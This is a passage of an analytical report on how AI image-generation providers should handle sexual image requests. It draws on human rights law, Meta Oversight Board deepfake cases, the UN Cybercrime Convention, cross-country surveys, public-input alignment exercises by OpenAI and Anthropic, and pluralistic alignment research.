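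So the two bodies disagree about who should decide on Request A. The European approach could accept both Denmark's law and Indonesia's, while the UN committee's approach would require Indonesia to justify its ban with evidence. *Handyside* is weaker support for a total ban than it first appears, because the book was meant for children of 12 and over. The European Court went further in 1988 by upholding fines over sexual paintings at a Swiss exhibition, but that exhibition was open to the public with no age limit. Neither body has recognised a general right to pornography.

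### What a company owes when the law conflicts with rights

The Covenant binds states, while the main standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not law, companies should respect internationally recognised rights wherever they operate, even if the local government doesn't, and avoid contributing to abuses by others.

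Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, when local law conflicts with internationally recognised human rights, a company should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights as far as it can, and be able to show what it tried. It should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking the law. The Principles don't tell companies to defy a government whenever they disagree with it.

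If Indonesia forbids the picture in Request A, a provider can refuse it to users there and tell them why, without restricting users elsewhere. Being unable to get an explicit drawing is not a gross abuse, though some free-speech advocates would regret the refusal.

Requests for records are more dangerous. A woman might make the picture in Request D in a country that punishes people for producing pornography. If a former partner leaked it and she complained, the police could ask the provider for her prompts and the photograph she uploaded, and the provider would be supplying evidence against her. In 2004, in a case unrelated to sexual images, Yahoo gave Chinese police account information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence.

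Under the Guiding Principles, the provider should at least challenge such an order where it can and hand over no more than the order strictly requires. But a court may insist, so it is safer to delete the records quickly and have little to hand over. However, the same records could identify the man who made a fake nude of his colleague. A provider could reasonably keep records of refused attempts to undress other people for longer than records of what a user made of herself, if it can tell them apart.

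### Two fake nudes on Meta's platforms

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) reviewed two posts that broke the same worldwide Meta rule, but Meta protected the woman in one much faster than the woman in the other.

An Instagram account that shared only AI-made or altered pictures of Indian women posted a nude picture of an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta looked at the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the user went to the Oversight Board and it took up the case.

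The other picture, posted in a Facebook group for AI art, showed an American public figure nude while someone groped her. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical copy posted by a different user and added it to a bank of forbidden images. Software removes new posts that match the bank, so this post came down automatically. Meta added the Indian woman's picture to the bank only after the Board asked why it wasn't there. The company explained that news reports had alerted it to the American picture, and that there had been none about the Indian one.

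These two cases show that a written common minimum doesn't always protect people equally, but they can't prove a general bias against Indian women. A company that waits for news coverage before acting will better protect women whom journalists write about, and hardly anyone will write about the colleague in Request B.

The Oversight Board used the tests in Article 19 to review Meta's rule because Meta has committed to the Guiding Principles. It found that removing the pictures served the legitimate aim of protecting the women's privacy, health and freedom from discrimination. It also found that no milder measure would be enough. A "made with AI" label would tell viewers the pictures were fake, but the harm came from people sharing and looking at them.

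The Board was more critical of the wording of Meta's rule, which banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" as a form of bullying and harassment. An Indian organisation that helps victims get such pictures removed told the Board it had never heard of the rule. The Board thought "non-consensual" would be clearer than "derogatory", and recommended moving the ban into the policy on sexual exploitation. Its reasons resemble McGlynn's argument about motive. People post these pictures to attract followers, make money or amuse themselves, so a rule about bullying misdescribes much of what they do. Meta's internal definition already referred to pictures that were "likely to be unwanted by the target", which is a rough test of consent.

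Meta's separate rule on nudity wouldn't have helped the Indian woman, because it banned close-ups of nude buttocks and her picture showed her whole back. A rule based on what a picture shows can miss a fake like this one, even when the person shown clearly never agreed to it.

The Board also wanted Meta to treat signs of AI manipulation as evidence that the person shown had not consented. It acknowledged that Meta would then sometimes remove a picture that the person had agreed to. But it rejected a broader presumption that all intimate images are non-consensual, because that would have led Meta to remove too many lawful pictures.

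Meta has mostly not followed this advice, according to the Oversight Board's 2026 decision. The case concerned a short video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. A friend of the woman said the video impersonated her without her consent. Meta restricted it to adults instead of removing it, because the woman had not reported it herself and the company had no other sign that she was real. She had already closed her account. The age restriction might address concerns about decency, but not her lack of consent. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and held that sexual impersonation made with AI is non-consensual by default.

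### A treaty with a consent-based offence

So far, these rules have come from experts and from a board that a company created. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 24 December 2024, is closer to an agreement between governments. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 16 requires each party to make it a crime to sell, distribute or publish an adult's intimate image online "without the consent of the person depicted".

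Under that definition, a woman can't commit the offence with a picture of herself, so the article doesn't support prosecutions like Judith Heard's. But the definition is narrow. It covers only a "visual recording", made by any means, that exposes the person's sexual parts or shows sexual activity, and the scene must have been "private at the time of the recording". This wording suits leaked photographs but fits fakes badly, because no private moment took place. A court might stretch it to cover the fake nude in Request B, and countries are free to pass broader laws, but the treaty doesn't clearly require them to. The treaty doesn't cover the bikini or the veil in Request C, and it doesn't require countries to punish anyone for making a picture.

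ARTICLE 19 and Human Rights Watch warned in their *Comments on the Draft Text of the United Nations Cybercrime Convention* (2023) that the draft article on intimate images could criminalise survivors. They asked negotiators to focus the article on the lack of freely given consent and to cover people who capture such images without permission. The final article makes lack of consent part of the offence but does not cover capturing the images.

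The treaty would help the woman in London a little. It requires each country to be able to try offences committed on its territory, and allows it to try offences against its nationals abroad. If its courts accept that a fake counts, Britain could therefore claim the right to prosecute the man in America for sending the picture, but it would still need America to hand him over.

The UN Cybercrime Convention is not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. States can sign until 31 December, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. The United States has not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Australia, Britain, China, Iran, Malaysia and Saudi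 Arabia signed at or just after the opening ceremony in October 2025, and that Indonesia and India signed in September 2026.

A signature expresses support but doesn't oblige a state to enact the offence, and many governments may have signed because of other articles. National laws are better evidence. Blum-Dumontet reports that in January 2025, 67 countries had laws that met the standard in Article 16, and 18 others, including the United States and Japan, had weaker ones.

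The same convention could also put victims at risk. States must collect and share electronic evidence for any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law. Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that many governments treat protected conduct, such as same-sex relationships, as serious crime. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* gives the example of a Russian law under which a second conviction for displaying a rainbow flag carries up to four years in prison, which would qualify.

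Decency laws can also qualify. Indonesia's Pornography Law and Tanzania's ban on publishing pornography online both carry prison terms of well over four years, and both countries have signed the treaty. Once it is in force, a Tanzanian prosecutor could ask another party for a woman's messages to show that she "caused" the publication of her own leaked picture.

The other party may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. It could also cite the convention's statement that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. These safeguards work only if an official notices the problem and chooses to act. Outside groups could help to expose misuse, but *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that states still disagree about the role of such groups at the treaty's meetings, and that some proposals would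 restrict mention of particular countries.

### Are human rights one culture's values?

Qatar was the first country to ratify the convention, in February 2026. It immediately declared that it was not bound by Article 16 or by the articles on child abuse material and grooming, saying that they contradict Islamic Sharia, its national legislation and its "social and cultural values".

Qatar gave no further explanation, but it is hardly defending fake nudes or the abuse of children. A plausible reason is that it thinks the articles on images make too much depend on consent. Article 16 punishes only those who share a picture without consent, and the article on child abuse material lets states exempt some consensual images that people keep private. A government that considers all such pictures wrong may not want to endorse a distinction based on consent.

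This worry dates back to at least 1947, when the American Anthropological Association's executive board asked how a universal declaration of rights could be more than a statement of Western values. One common reply is that people from Lebanon, China and India helped to draft the Universal Declaration, and that most of the world's governments have since joined the Covenant. But China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, Malaysia has done neither, and a government's signature may be weak evidence of what its citizens think.

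A better reply is to ask which rule the critic objects to. Morality-based and consent-based laws both prohibit Request B, so the rule against fake nudes does not depend on a belief in human rights.

The objection is stronger against Request A. Someone who lets adults make explicit pictures unless a government can prove harm has already decided that freedom matters more than a shared moral environment. Devlin would have started by putting the shared moral environment first, and no treaty shows that he was wrong.

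Who gets to speak for a culture also matters. Petitioners in Uganda defeated the country's pornography law, and Desire Luzinda was in Uganda when a minister ordered her arrest. Anyone who calls consent a foreign idea has to explain why the minister's view of Ugandan values should count for more than the petitioners' or Luzinda's.

Critics of Western standards have a good point about Request C, though it supports more protection. Experts told the Oversight Board that many platforms use "Western-centric definitions of sexual harm", which focus on nudity and sexual acts. They described dangers from clothed pictures much like those in Chayn's interviews. The Board agreed that Meta should judge harm in its local context. Article 16 has the same gap as the platforms' definitions, since it covers only exposed sexual parts and sexual activity.

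### What this settles for the four requests

Human rights law gives a provider ample reason to refuse Request B in every country. Making the fake would contribute to an invasion of the colleague's privacy, and refusing barely limits the user's freedom of expression. Governments that disagree about much else have accepted a similar principle for real pictures, though not yet clearly for fakes.

For Request C, a common human rights standard gives a reason to protect people but no precise boundary. The right to privacy doesn't specify body parts, so a provider may refuse to edit a picture of a real woman to remove her veil or put her in a bikini. It has to be more careful about refusing pictures of political figures, because the UN Human Rights Committee gives particular weight to free debate about them and holds that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. The provider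 should usually allow a clothed caricature of a minister, but a picture that merely undresses her is much harder to defend as debate.

Human rights standards do not settle Request A. The Covenant lets states restrict such pictures to protect morals, UN and European bodies disagree about how closely to review those restrictions, and nobody has a human right to use a particular company's image generator. A provider can follow local law on these pictures without wronging an identifiable person. Where the law permits the picture, the provider still has to decide whether to generate it.

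Imprisoning the adult in Request D for a picture of herself that she keeps private is hard to reconcile with her rights to privacy and expression, even if her government's purpose is to protect morals. No treaty settles whether a provider should make the picture for her. Before offering the service, the provider should find out what the police in her country could do with its records.

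## What do people in different countries say, and can asking them settle the rules?

Where human rights law gives no clear answer, as with Request A and parts of Request C, a provider could ask a sample of ordinary people what its model should make. It helps to separate disagreement about sexual content in general from disagreement about sexual images made without consent.

### How people judge sexual deepfakes

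The best evidence on consent comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Only 28% already knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the questionnaire included an explanation. Respondents then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with the statement that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without their permission.

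| Country | Average agreement (1 to 7) | Victims of deepfake pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| Belgium | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| France | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| Mexico | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Poland | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| Spain | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1.8 | 2.3% |

The median answer in every country was 1, so at least half of the respondents in each disagreed as strongly as they could. The averages for the most and least tolerant countries were 0.4 points apart. Men agreed with the statement 0.34 points more than women, so the gap between men and women was almost as large as the widest gap between countries.

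Respondents also rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). They rated posting a real intimate image without consent 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake. The gap is small, but it gives some support to Koplin, who wants the law to distinguish real images from fakes. Respondents rated sharing a deepfake 0.68 points higher than watching one.

Fame made almost no difference to respondents, who rated watching a deepfake of an ordinary person only 0.03 points higher than watching one of a celebrity. X's January rule in effect protected film stars less than private individuals, and people in these ten countries would probably see little reason to treat the two groups differently.

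Across the ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. Men reported this more often than women, which is surprising because nearly all the downloadable models of real people that the Oxford researchers counted depicted women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers who threaten men may never post the fakes online, and that the actresses and singers in many public deepfakes rarely answer surveys. Surveys also miss the many victims who never find out.

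The same survey also covered real images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based abuse, about ten times the figure for deepfakes. Men and women reported it equally often, but women described greater harm. Nearly a third of victims had told nobody. These figures don't measure what people think the rules should be.

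Brigham, Wei and colleagues, in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans about imaginary deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such fakes without consent, and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of people who merely sought out such material. Respondents most often cited lack of consent as the reason something was unacceptable, according to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Respondents were also more lenient towards an intimate partner than a stranger, provided the partner meant no harm.

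A provider shouldn't copy that leniency. In the ten-country survey, most victims of image-based abuse said the person responsible was a current or former partner. An image generator can't distinguish a harmless partner from a vindictive one, and a partner who means no harm can ask for consent first.

The ten-country survey leaves out many of the places where agreement would be hardest to find. Six of the countries are in Europe and only one is in Asia. None is in Africa or the Middle East, and none has a Muslim majority. Umbach and colleagues describe one study from China, but it covered deepfakes in general, not just sexual ones. In that study, people familiar with deepfakes judged them partly by whether the person shown had given informed consent.

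The answers also don't reveal people's reasons. Someone who thinks all pornography corrupts its viewers would say that the victim of a deepfake should be upset, and so would someone who cares only about consent. The survey therefore shows wide agreement on Request B, but it doesn't show that people accept consent as the standard.

### How people judge sexual content

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues come closer to the question about sexual content itself in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), a study funded by Facebook. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted each type, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers converted the amounts to a common scale, averaged them and ranked the 66 types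 in each country, with rank 1 as the most severe.

The table gives the median rank of two groups of content. The first includes adult sexual activity and sexually explicit language. The second includes child abuse and other harm to vulnerable people.

| Country | Sexual content | Harm to vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| India | 30.5 | 13 |
| Philippines | 32 | 9 |
| United States | 32 | 5.5 |
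| Indonesia | 37.5 | 16 |
| Turkey | 37.5 | 9 |
| Brazil | 39.5 | 9 |
| Vietnam | 43.5 | 18 |

Countries disagreed sharply about how serious some sexual content is. Adult sexual activity ranked 43 places higher in the country that took it most seriously than in the country that took it least seriously. The gap for sexually explicit language was just as wide.

They disagreed less about intimate images of adults posted without consent, which weren't among the eighteen types of content with a gap of at least 33 places. The gap could still have been as large as 32 places, which would be considerable disagreement. Egyptians ranked these images as more severe than people elsewhere did, while Brazilians and Americans ranked them as less severe. The lower ranking doesn't mean Brazilians and Americans approved of the images, because a type of content drops down the list whenever people rank something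 else, such as graphic violence, above it.

Egyptians also ranked explicit language and sexual solicitation high, and these don't expose anyone's image. So their view of leaked pictures could come from concern about consent, decency or both. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, and they warn against explaining the results with cultural stereotypes.

Indonesia's result is a good reason to heed that warning. Its Pornography Law is strict, yet Indonesians ranked sexual content as less severe, relative to other content, than Americans did. Facebook users who join online panels may be more liberal than other Indonesians. Even so, a provider that infers people's views from their country's laws could be wrong.

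It would be dangerous to use the rankings as rules. Each participant rated only half of the 66 types, so each country's rank for a type rests on about 100 people's ratings. One of the two widest gaps between countries, 45 places, was for the sexualisation of minors, although the countries agreed on how serious child exploitation is. A provider that turned these ranks into rules would protect teenagers less in some countries than in others. Jiang and colleagues want platforms to adapt more of their rules to each country, but they reject this kind of use of the rankings because "a value being accepted does not make it right".

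Together, the two surveys suggest that people disagree a good deal about sexual content and much less about images made without consent. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because the United States is the only country in both surveys and the questions were different. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask the same people in each country about both an explicit picture of an imaginary adult and a fake nude of a real adult.

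Neither survey covers the removed veil in Request C. Jiang and colleagues took their 66 types from platforms' rules, and they acknowledge that such categories reflect an urban American view. People elsewhere may suffer harms that no platform has listed, and a survey based on platforms' rules won't cover them.

### How OpenAI asked the public

A survey of attitudes still has to be turned into rules for a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for the Model Spec. It worked as follows:

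1. OpenAI wrote prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion.
2. It generated four answers to each prompt. Three represented different views of how a model should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
3. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. They ranked the four answers, gave their reasons and rated criteria for a good answer.
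4. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers according to it.
5. Researchers looked for places where the two rankings differed and drafted changes to the Model Spec. In one version of this step, a model drafted the changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted them.
6. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

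On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which OpenAI admits leaves a lot open. Participants never had to read the document itself, so the figure isn't an approval rating for it. Developers had also trained the model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement. The average includes subjects such as honesty and fairness, where agreement was high, so it is a poor measure of agreement on the sexual content on which people and the Model Spec diverged.

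### The erotica proposal

A large share of participants supported one proposal to let consenting adults generate erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results. OpenAI said the proposal matched what it already intended, but put it off because doing it responsibly needed more research and product work.

Participants supported something narrower than Request A. A copy of OpenAI's page kept by Longterm Wiki includes a sample prompt for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini. This is a written story about imaginary people, and someone who would allow it might still object to a realistic picture. OpenAI also had to infer support for a general rule from reactions to particular answers, and it did not later ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

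Participants judged each prompt by itself. OpenAI itself uses erotica to illustrate the problem with this, because people said whether they wanted it without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI's advisers raised both concerns about adult mode. Participants might have ranked the answers differently if they had known how often the company's age-estimation software mistook minors for adults.

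This makes OpenAI's decision to wait easier to defend. It also means the exercise couldn't have settled the question with any number of participants. Someone who supports erotica for adults in principle may oppose it once they know how many children would get access, but a ranking of four answers records only their support in principle.

### What an average leaves out

OpenAI later published the participants' criteria, which show more of their disagreement than the rankings do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for answering them. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this), and could also write their own.

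The researchers then used the criteria to score answers. For each criterion an answer met, they multiplied the criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. They added up the results and divided by the highest achievable total. Criteria that more people rated therefore count more, but not in proportion to the number of raters. If two criteria have the same average rating, one that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated.

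That weighting matters because participants never saw the criteria others had written. If one woman had written that a picture of her without her headscarf could put her in danger, nobody else could have rated her point, even if many would have agreed with it on reading it.

The researchers tested the scores by asking 982 people, most of them from the original group, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons, so they are a better guide to the group's average preference than to any one member's. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 80% because the new answers were more alike and so harder to rank.

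The researchers also made a shorter version that keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The short version omits that criterion but includes criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality.

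Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four final criteria requires the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. An answer probably can't do both, and many people in Kenya, one of the countries in the sample, would reject the second. The researchers don't present their criteria as correct answers, but a provider that used the short version as a rulebook would be taking a side on sexual morality while appearing to report a consensus.

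### Anthropic's earlier method

In 2023, Anthropic tried a different approach, called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could also add statements for others to vote on.

The voting software sorted people into groups that tended to vote alike. To find common ground, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. With two groups of equal size, if 95% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement, its average support is 67.5% and its score is 0.38. If 65% of each group agrees, the average is slightly lower, at 65%, but the score is higher, at 0.42. The method therefore favours statements that no group strongly opposes.

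Anthropic turned the winning statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a small model on them. That model showed less social bias than a similar model trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. OpenAI, by contrast, sent the public's principles to internal reviewers as proposals. But Anthropic built its model for research, and everyone who voted lived in the United States.

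Anthropic's method would probably produce a rule against the fake nude in Request B, because people with very different morals oppose such images. It might produce no rule on Request A. If one group wanted to allow explicit pictures of imaginary adults and another wanted to ban them, neither statement would score well, and the provider would still have to decide whether to allow them.

### Who had a say?

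OpenAI's sample was more international than Anthropic's but still far from representative of the world. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The other 18 countries had an average of fewer than 40 participants each, too few to show what people in any of them think. Everyone had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. In a country such as India or Mexico, that requirement favours educated people, who may have more liberal views on sex than the rest of the population.

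OpenAI also kept the final say. Its reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data couldn't show. The company says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, and users can't override the erotica rule. Participants couldn't vote on that arrangement or appeal.

Some of this is reasonable. A company answers in court for what its model produces, so it can't let 1,000 strangers decide, and the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of a bad rule. OpenAI also disclosed its method's weaknesses and released the data, so outsiders can check its conclusions. Without the exercise, its employees would have made the same decisions with less information. But in March 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which is too generous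 a description of a consultation whose results the company can set aside.

Neither company's exercise gave special weight to the views of the people most likely to appear in sexual deepfakes. Women and men counted equally, as they would in an election. In the ten-country survey, women judged every act involving deepfakes more harshly than men did, and men were 3.5 times as likely as women to say they had watched one of a celebrity. Averaging women's and men's answers gives the people who watch such images as much influence as the people who appear in them.

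### When should a majority decide?

How much a survey should count depends on what makes the image wrong. Under a community standards test like the one in *Miller*, a good survey would be relevant evidence. Devlin might have welcomed one, but Hart would have replied that even a large majority's disapproval doesn't justify a ban. The Japanese Chatterley ruling shows that some defenders of public morals wouldn't accept a poll either.

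For Request A, a provider could reasonably give weight to a well-designed national survey, at least where the law permits the picture. The survey would need to be in the local language, describe a realistic picture instead of a novella, and tell people about the risk to children before asking their opinion. It would be a better guide to local values than a guess by staff in San Francisco.

Only the colleague's opinion matters for Request B. Even if 90% of people in her country saw nothing wrong with a fake nude, she still wouldn't have agreed to one. Benn's argument that nobody can consent to pornography on another person's behalf applies to a majority as well as to a husband.

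Surveys could be most useful for Request C, because the model can't ask the woman in the photograph what she would mind. A provider could ask women in each country which edits of their own pictures would humiliate or endanger them. It should then count how many would be seriously hurt rather than average their answers. If one woman in ten feared violence over a picture without her headscarf, the other nine might bring the average close to "harmless". The provider would still have a good reason to refuse the edit, since users would lose very little and the model can't know whether the woman in the photograph is one who fears violence.

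## What do pluralistic alignment proposals offer here?

When developers train AI models on people's preferences, they build in an average that can hide serious harm to a few people. *Pluralistic alignment* is research on making AI systems serve people with different values rather than follow one averaged set of preferences. Most of it concerns chatbots that answer questions, so it isn't obvious how the proposals would apply to a request for a picture.

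### How training hides disagreement

In a common training method, people compare two of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 60% of raters want an image generator to refuse a particular request and 40% want it to make the picture. The reward model learns to score refusal a little higher. Further training pushes the generator towards whatever scores higher, so it may refuse almost every time. The 40% then have no effect on its behaviour, and users can't tell from the refusals that anyone disagreed.

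Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this method treats human variation as noise. They compared language models' answers to survey questions with people's answers in Japan, the United States and Germany, using a measure that is zero when the proportions choosing each answer match and grows as they diverge. For Google's Gemma, the distance from the Japanese answers rose from 0.33 before preference training and similar adjustments to 0.51 afterwards. The distance grew for every model and country, though only from 0.42 to 0.43 for GPT-3 and Japan. The study tested older text models on multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about today's image generators.

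### Three designs

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, separately or combined in one reply. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers may exclude some answers, for instance for safety. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
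- **Steerable pluralism:** someone sets the model to a perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value, and its answers faithfully reflect that perspective.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would. If 30% of them would say yes, the model says yes 30% of the time.

A design doesn't settle whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field up to October 2026, argues that researchers must also name the people whose judgements define success. To show why, it imagines two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same answer to a question. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall figure of 50% exactly. A model could likewise match a country's overall opinion of sexual images while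 attributing men's views to women.

### The four requests under each design

Overton pluralism suits a question such as whether pornography is wrong. A good answer could present the views of Devlin, Hart and MacKinnon and leave the user to think. But a generator that receives Request A has to make the picture or refuse. Returning a range of pictures, from clothed to explicit, would still produce the one that objectors want nobody to have.

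The design can also go wrong when a user only asks a question. Suppose a tenth of the population sees nothing wrong with a fake nude of a colleague. It is unclear whether that share is "significant", but a chatbot that treated it as significant would present the fake as a reasonable option to someone who might be about to make one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance, but the developer still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

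Distributional pluralism produces worse results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of a population reject Request B and 10% accept it. A generator that copied this split would make 100 fake nudes for every 1,000 requests. A user who was refused could also try again, and would probably succeed within seven attempts. An even split on Request A would not be a compromise either, because anyone could get the image by asking a few times.

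Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this design can reproduce harmful answers in proportion to their popularity and is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They recommend it mainly for simulating a population, such as to test a survey. Even then, someone has to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing inequalities shape what people say, so a model that copies their answers may copy the inequalities too.

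| Request | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: imaginary adult | Can explain the disagreement, but not settle whether to make the picture | Follows the setting | Makes the picture some of the time |
| B: fake nude of a colleague | May present abuse as a reasonable option | Makes the fake if someone can set the model to allow it | Makes fakes unless nobody in the population approves |
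| C: degrading edit without nudity | Can explain why a veil matters to many women, but not what this woman minds | Can follow a local idea of intimacy | Exposes some women at random |
| D: consenting adult's own image | Same as A | Can allow the picture, but the setting doesn't prove who is asking | Refuses some women at random, whatever they want |

### Who holds the control?

Steerable pluralism is the only one of these designs that gives a usable answer to Requests A and D, but someone has to control the steering. That could be the user, the government of the user's country, or an *operator*, a business that builds its own service on the provider's model.

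*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model could follow an individual's values. A profile rates six moral concerns from 0 to 1: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model scores every possible response on the same concerns, and a formula picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile.

Suppose only two concerns matter for Request A, liberty and sanctity. Making the picture scores 0.9 for liberty and 0.1 for sanctity, while refusing scores 0.3 and 0.8. A user whose profile is 0.9 for liberty and 0.2 for sanctity is 0.1 away from making it and about 0.85 away from refusing, so the generator makes it. A user who cares much more about sanctity gets a refusal. That seems a sensible way to treat two adults who disagree about pornography. But on Request B, the colleague's interests would count only to the extent that the user's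 profile included them, and a user who set care to zero would steer the model towards the response that showed her no care.

Developers can also steer a model by country, with some success. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples, then trained separate versions of a model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training reduced the models' average error, measured against published scores for each country's culture, by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more typical of their country.

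The researchers asked evaluators whether the answers were "typical", not whether they agreed with them. Anyone designing a "Uganda" setting would have to choose between the views of the minister who ordered Desire Luzinda's arrest and those of the petitioners who defeated the pornography law. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give two more reasons for caution in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and their estimate of a culture's values shifted when they left out some demographic groups. People's answers to abstract questionnaires were also a weak guide to their priorities in concrete situations. For example, someone who says in a survey that tradition matters a great deal may still side with the woman in a leaked photograph.

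### Changing the safety rules without retraining

Operators can have their own rules under a method called controllable safety alignment. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, developed it for text. It works as follows:

1. The provider trains one model to obey a *safety config*, a plain-language description of what it may and may not write.
2. An authorised person at the operator, such as its safety expert, writes a config.
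3. The provider reviews the config and changes it if necessary.
4. The operator's users get a version of the model with the config in its system prompt. They can't write configs of their own.

To train the model in step 1, the researchers sort prompts by type of risk and pair them with many different configs. Each pair comes with a better and a worse answer, so the model learns that an answer's safety depends on the config. One test config was for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions and ruled out alcohol. When a user asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model wrote about a woman who served juice, coffee and tea. A comparison model that was given the config and some examples, but not this training, wrote about beer and wine.

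A judge scores each answer by rating its helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplying that by 1 if the answer follows the config or by −1 if it breaks it. A refusal normally scores 0. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt didn't work well. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.281 without them and 0.222 with five examples. The specially trained models did substantially better than models that relied on prompts, even with configs that weren't used in training.

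A provider could adapt this method to images. An adult service in Denmark might allow Request A, while a publisher in Jakarta uses the same model with a config that forbids it. This is more precise than a geoblock because it can also distinguish between services in the same country.

But the score measures how well a response follows the config, regardless of what the config allows. If an operator's config allowed fake nudes of real people, a helpful response to Request B would score up to 1 and a refusal would score 0. The colleague's only protection would be the provider's review in step 3. The reviewer would need a reason to reject that config while accepting the Danish one, and the method doesn't provide one.

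### The person who isn't using the model

The three designs also leave out the reason. Sorensen and colleagues define them in terms of a model, a question, a response, and either a set of perspectives or a population. The user asks the question and may choose the perspective, but the woman in the uploaded photograph has no role. The designs concern how well the model satisfies its users or the people whose opinions it copies. That is fair if those people live with the results, but in Request B it is the colleague who has to live with them.

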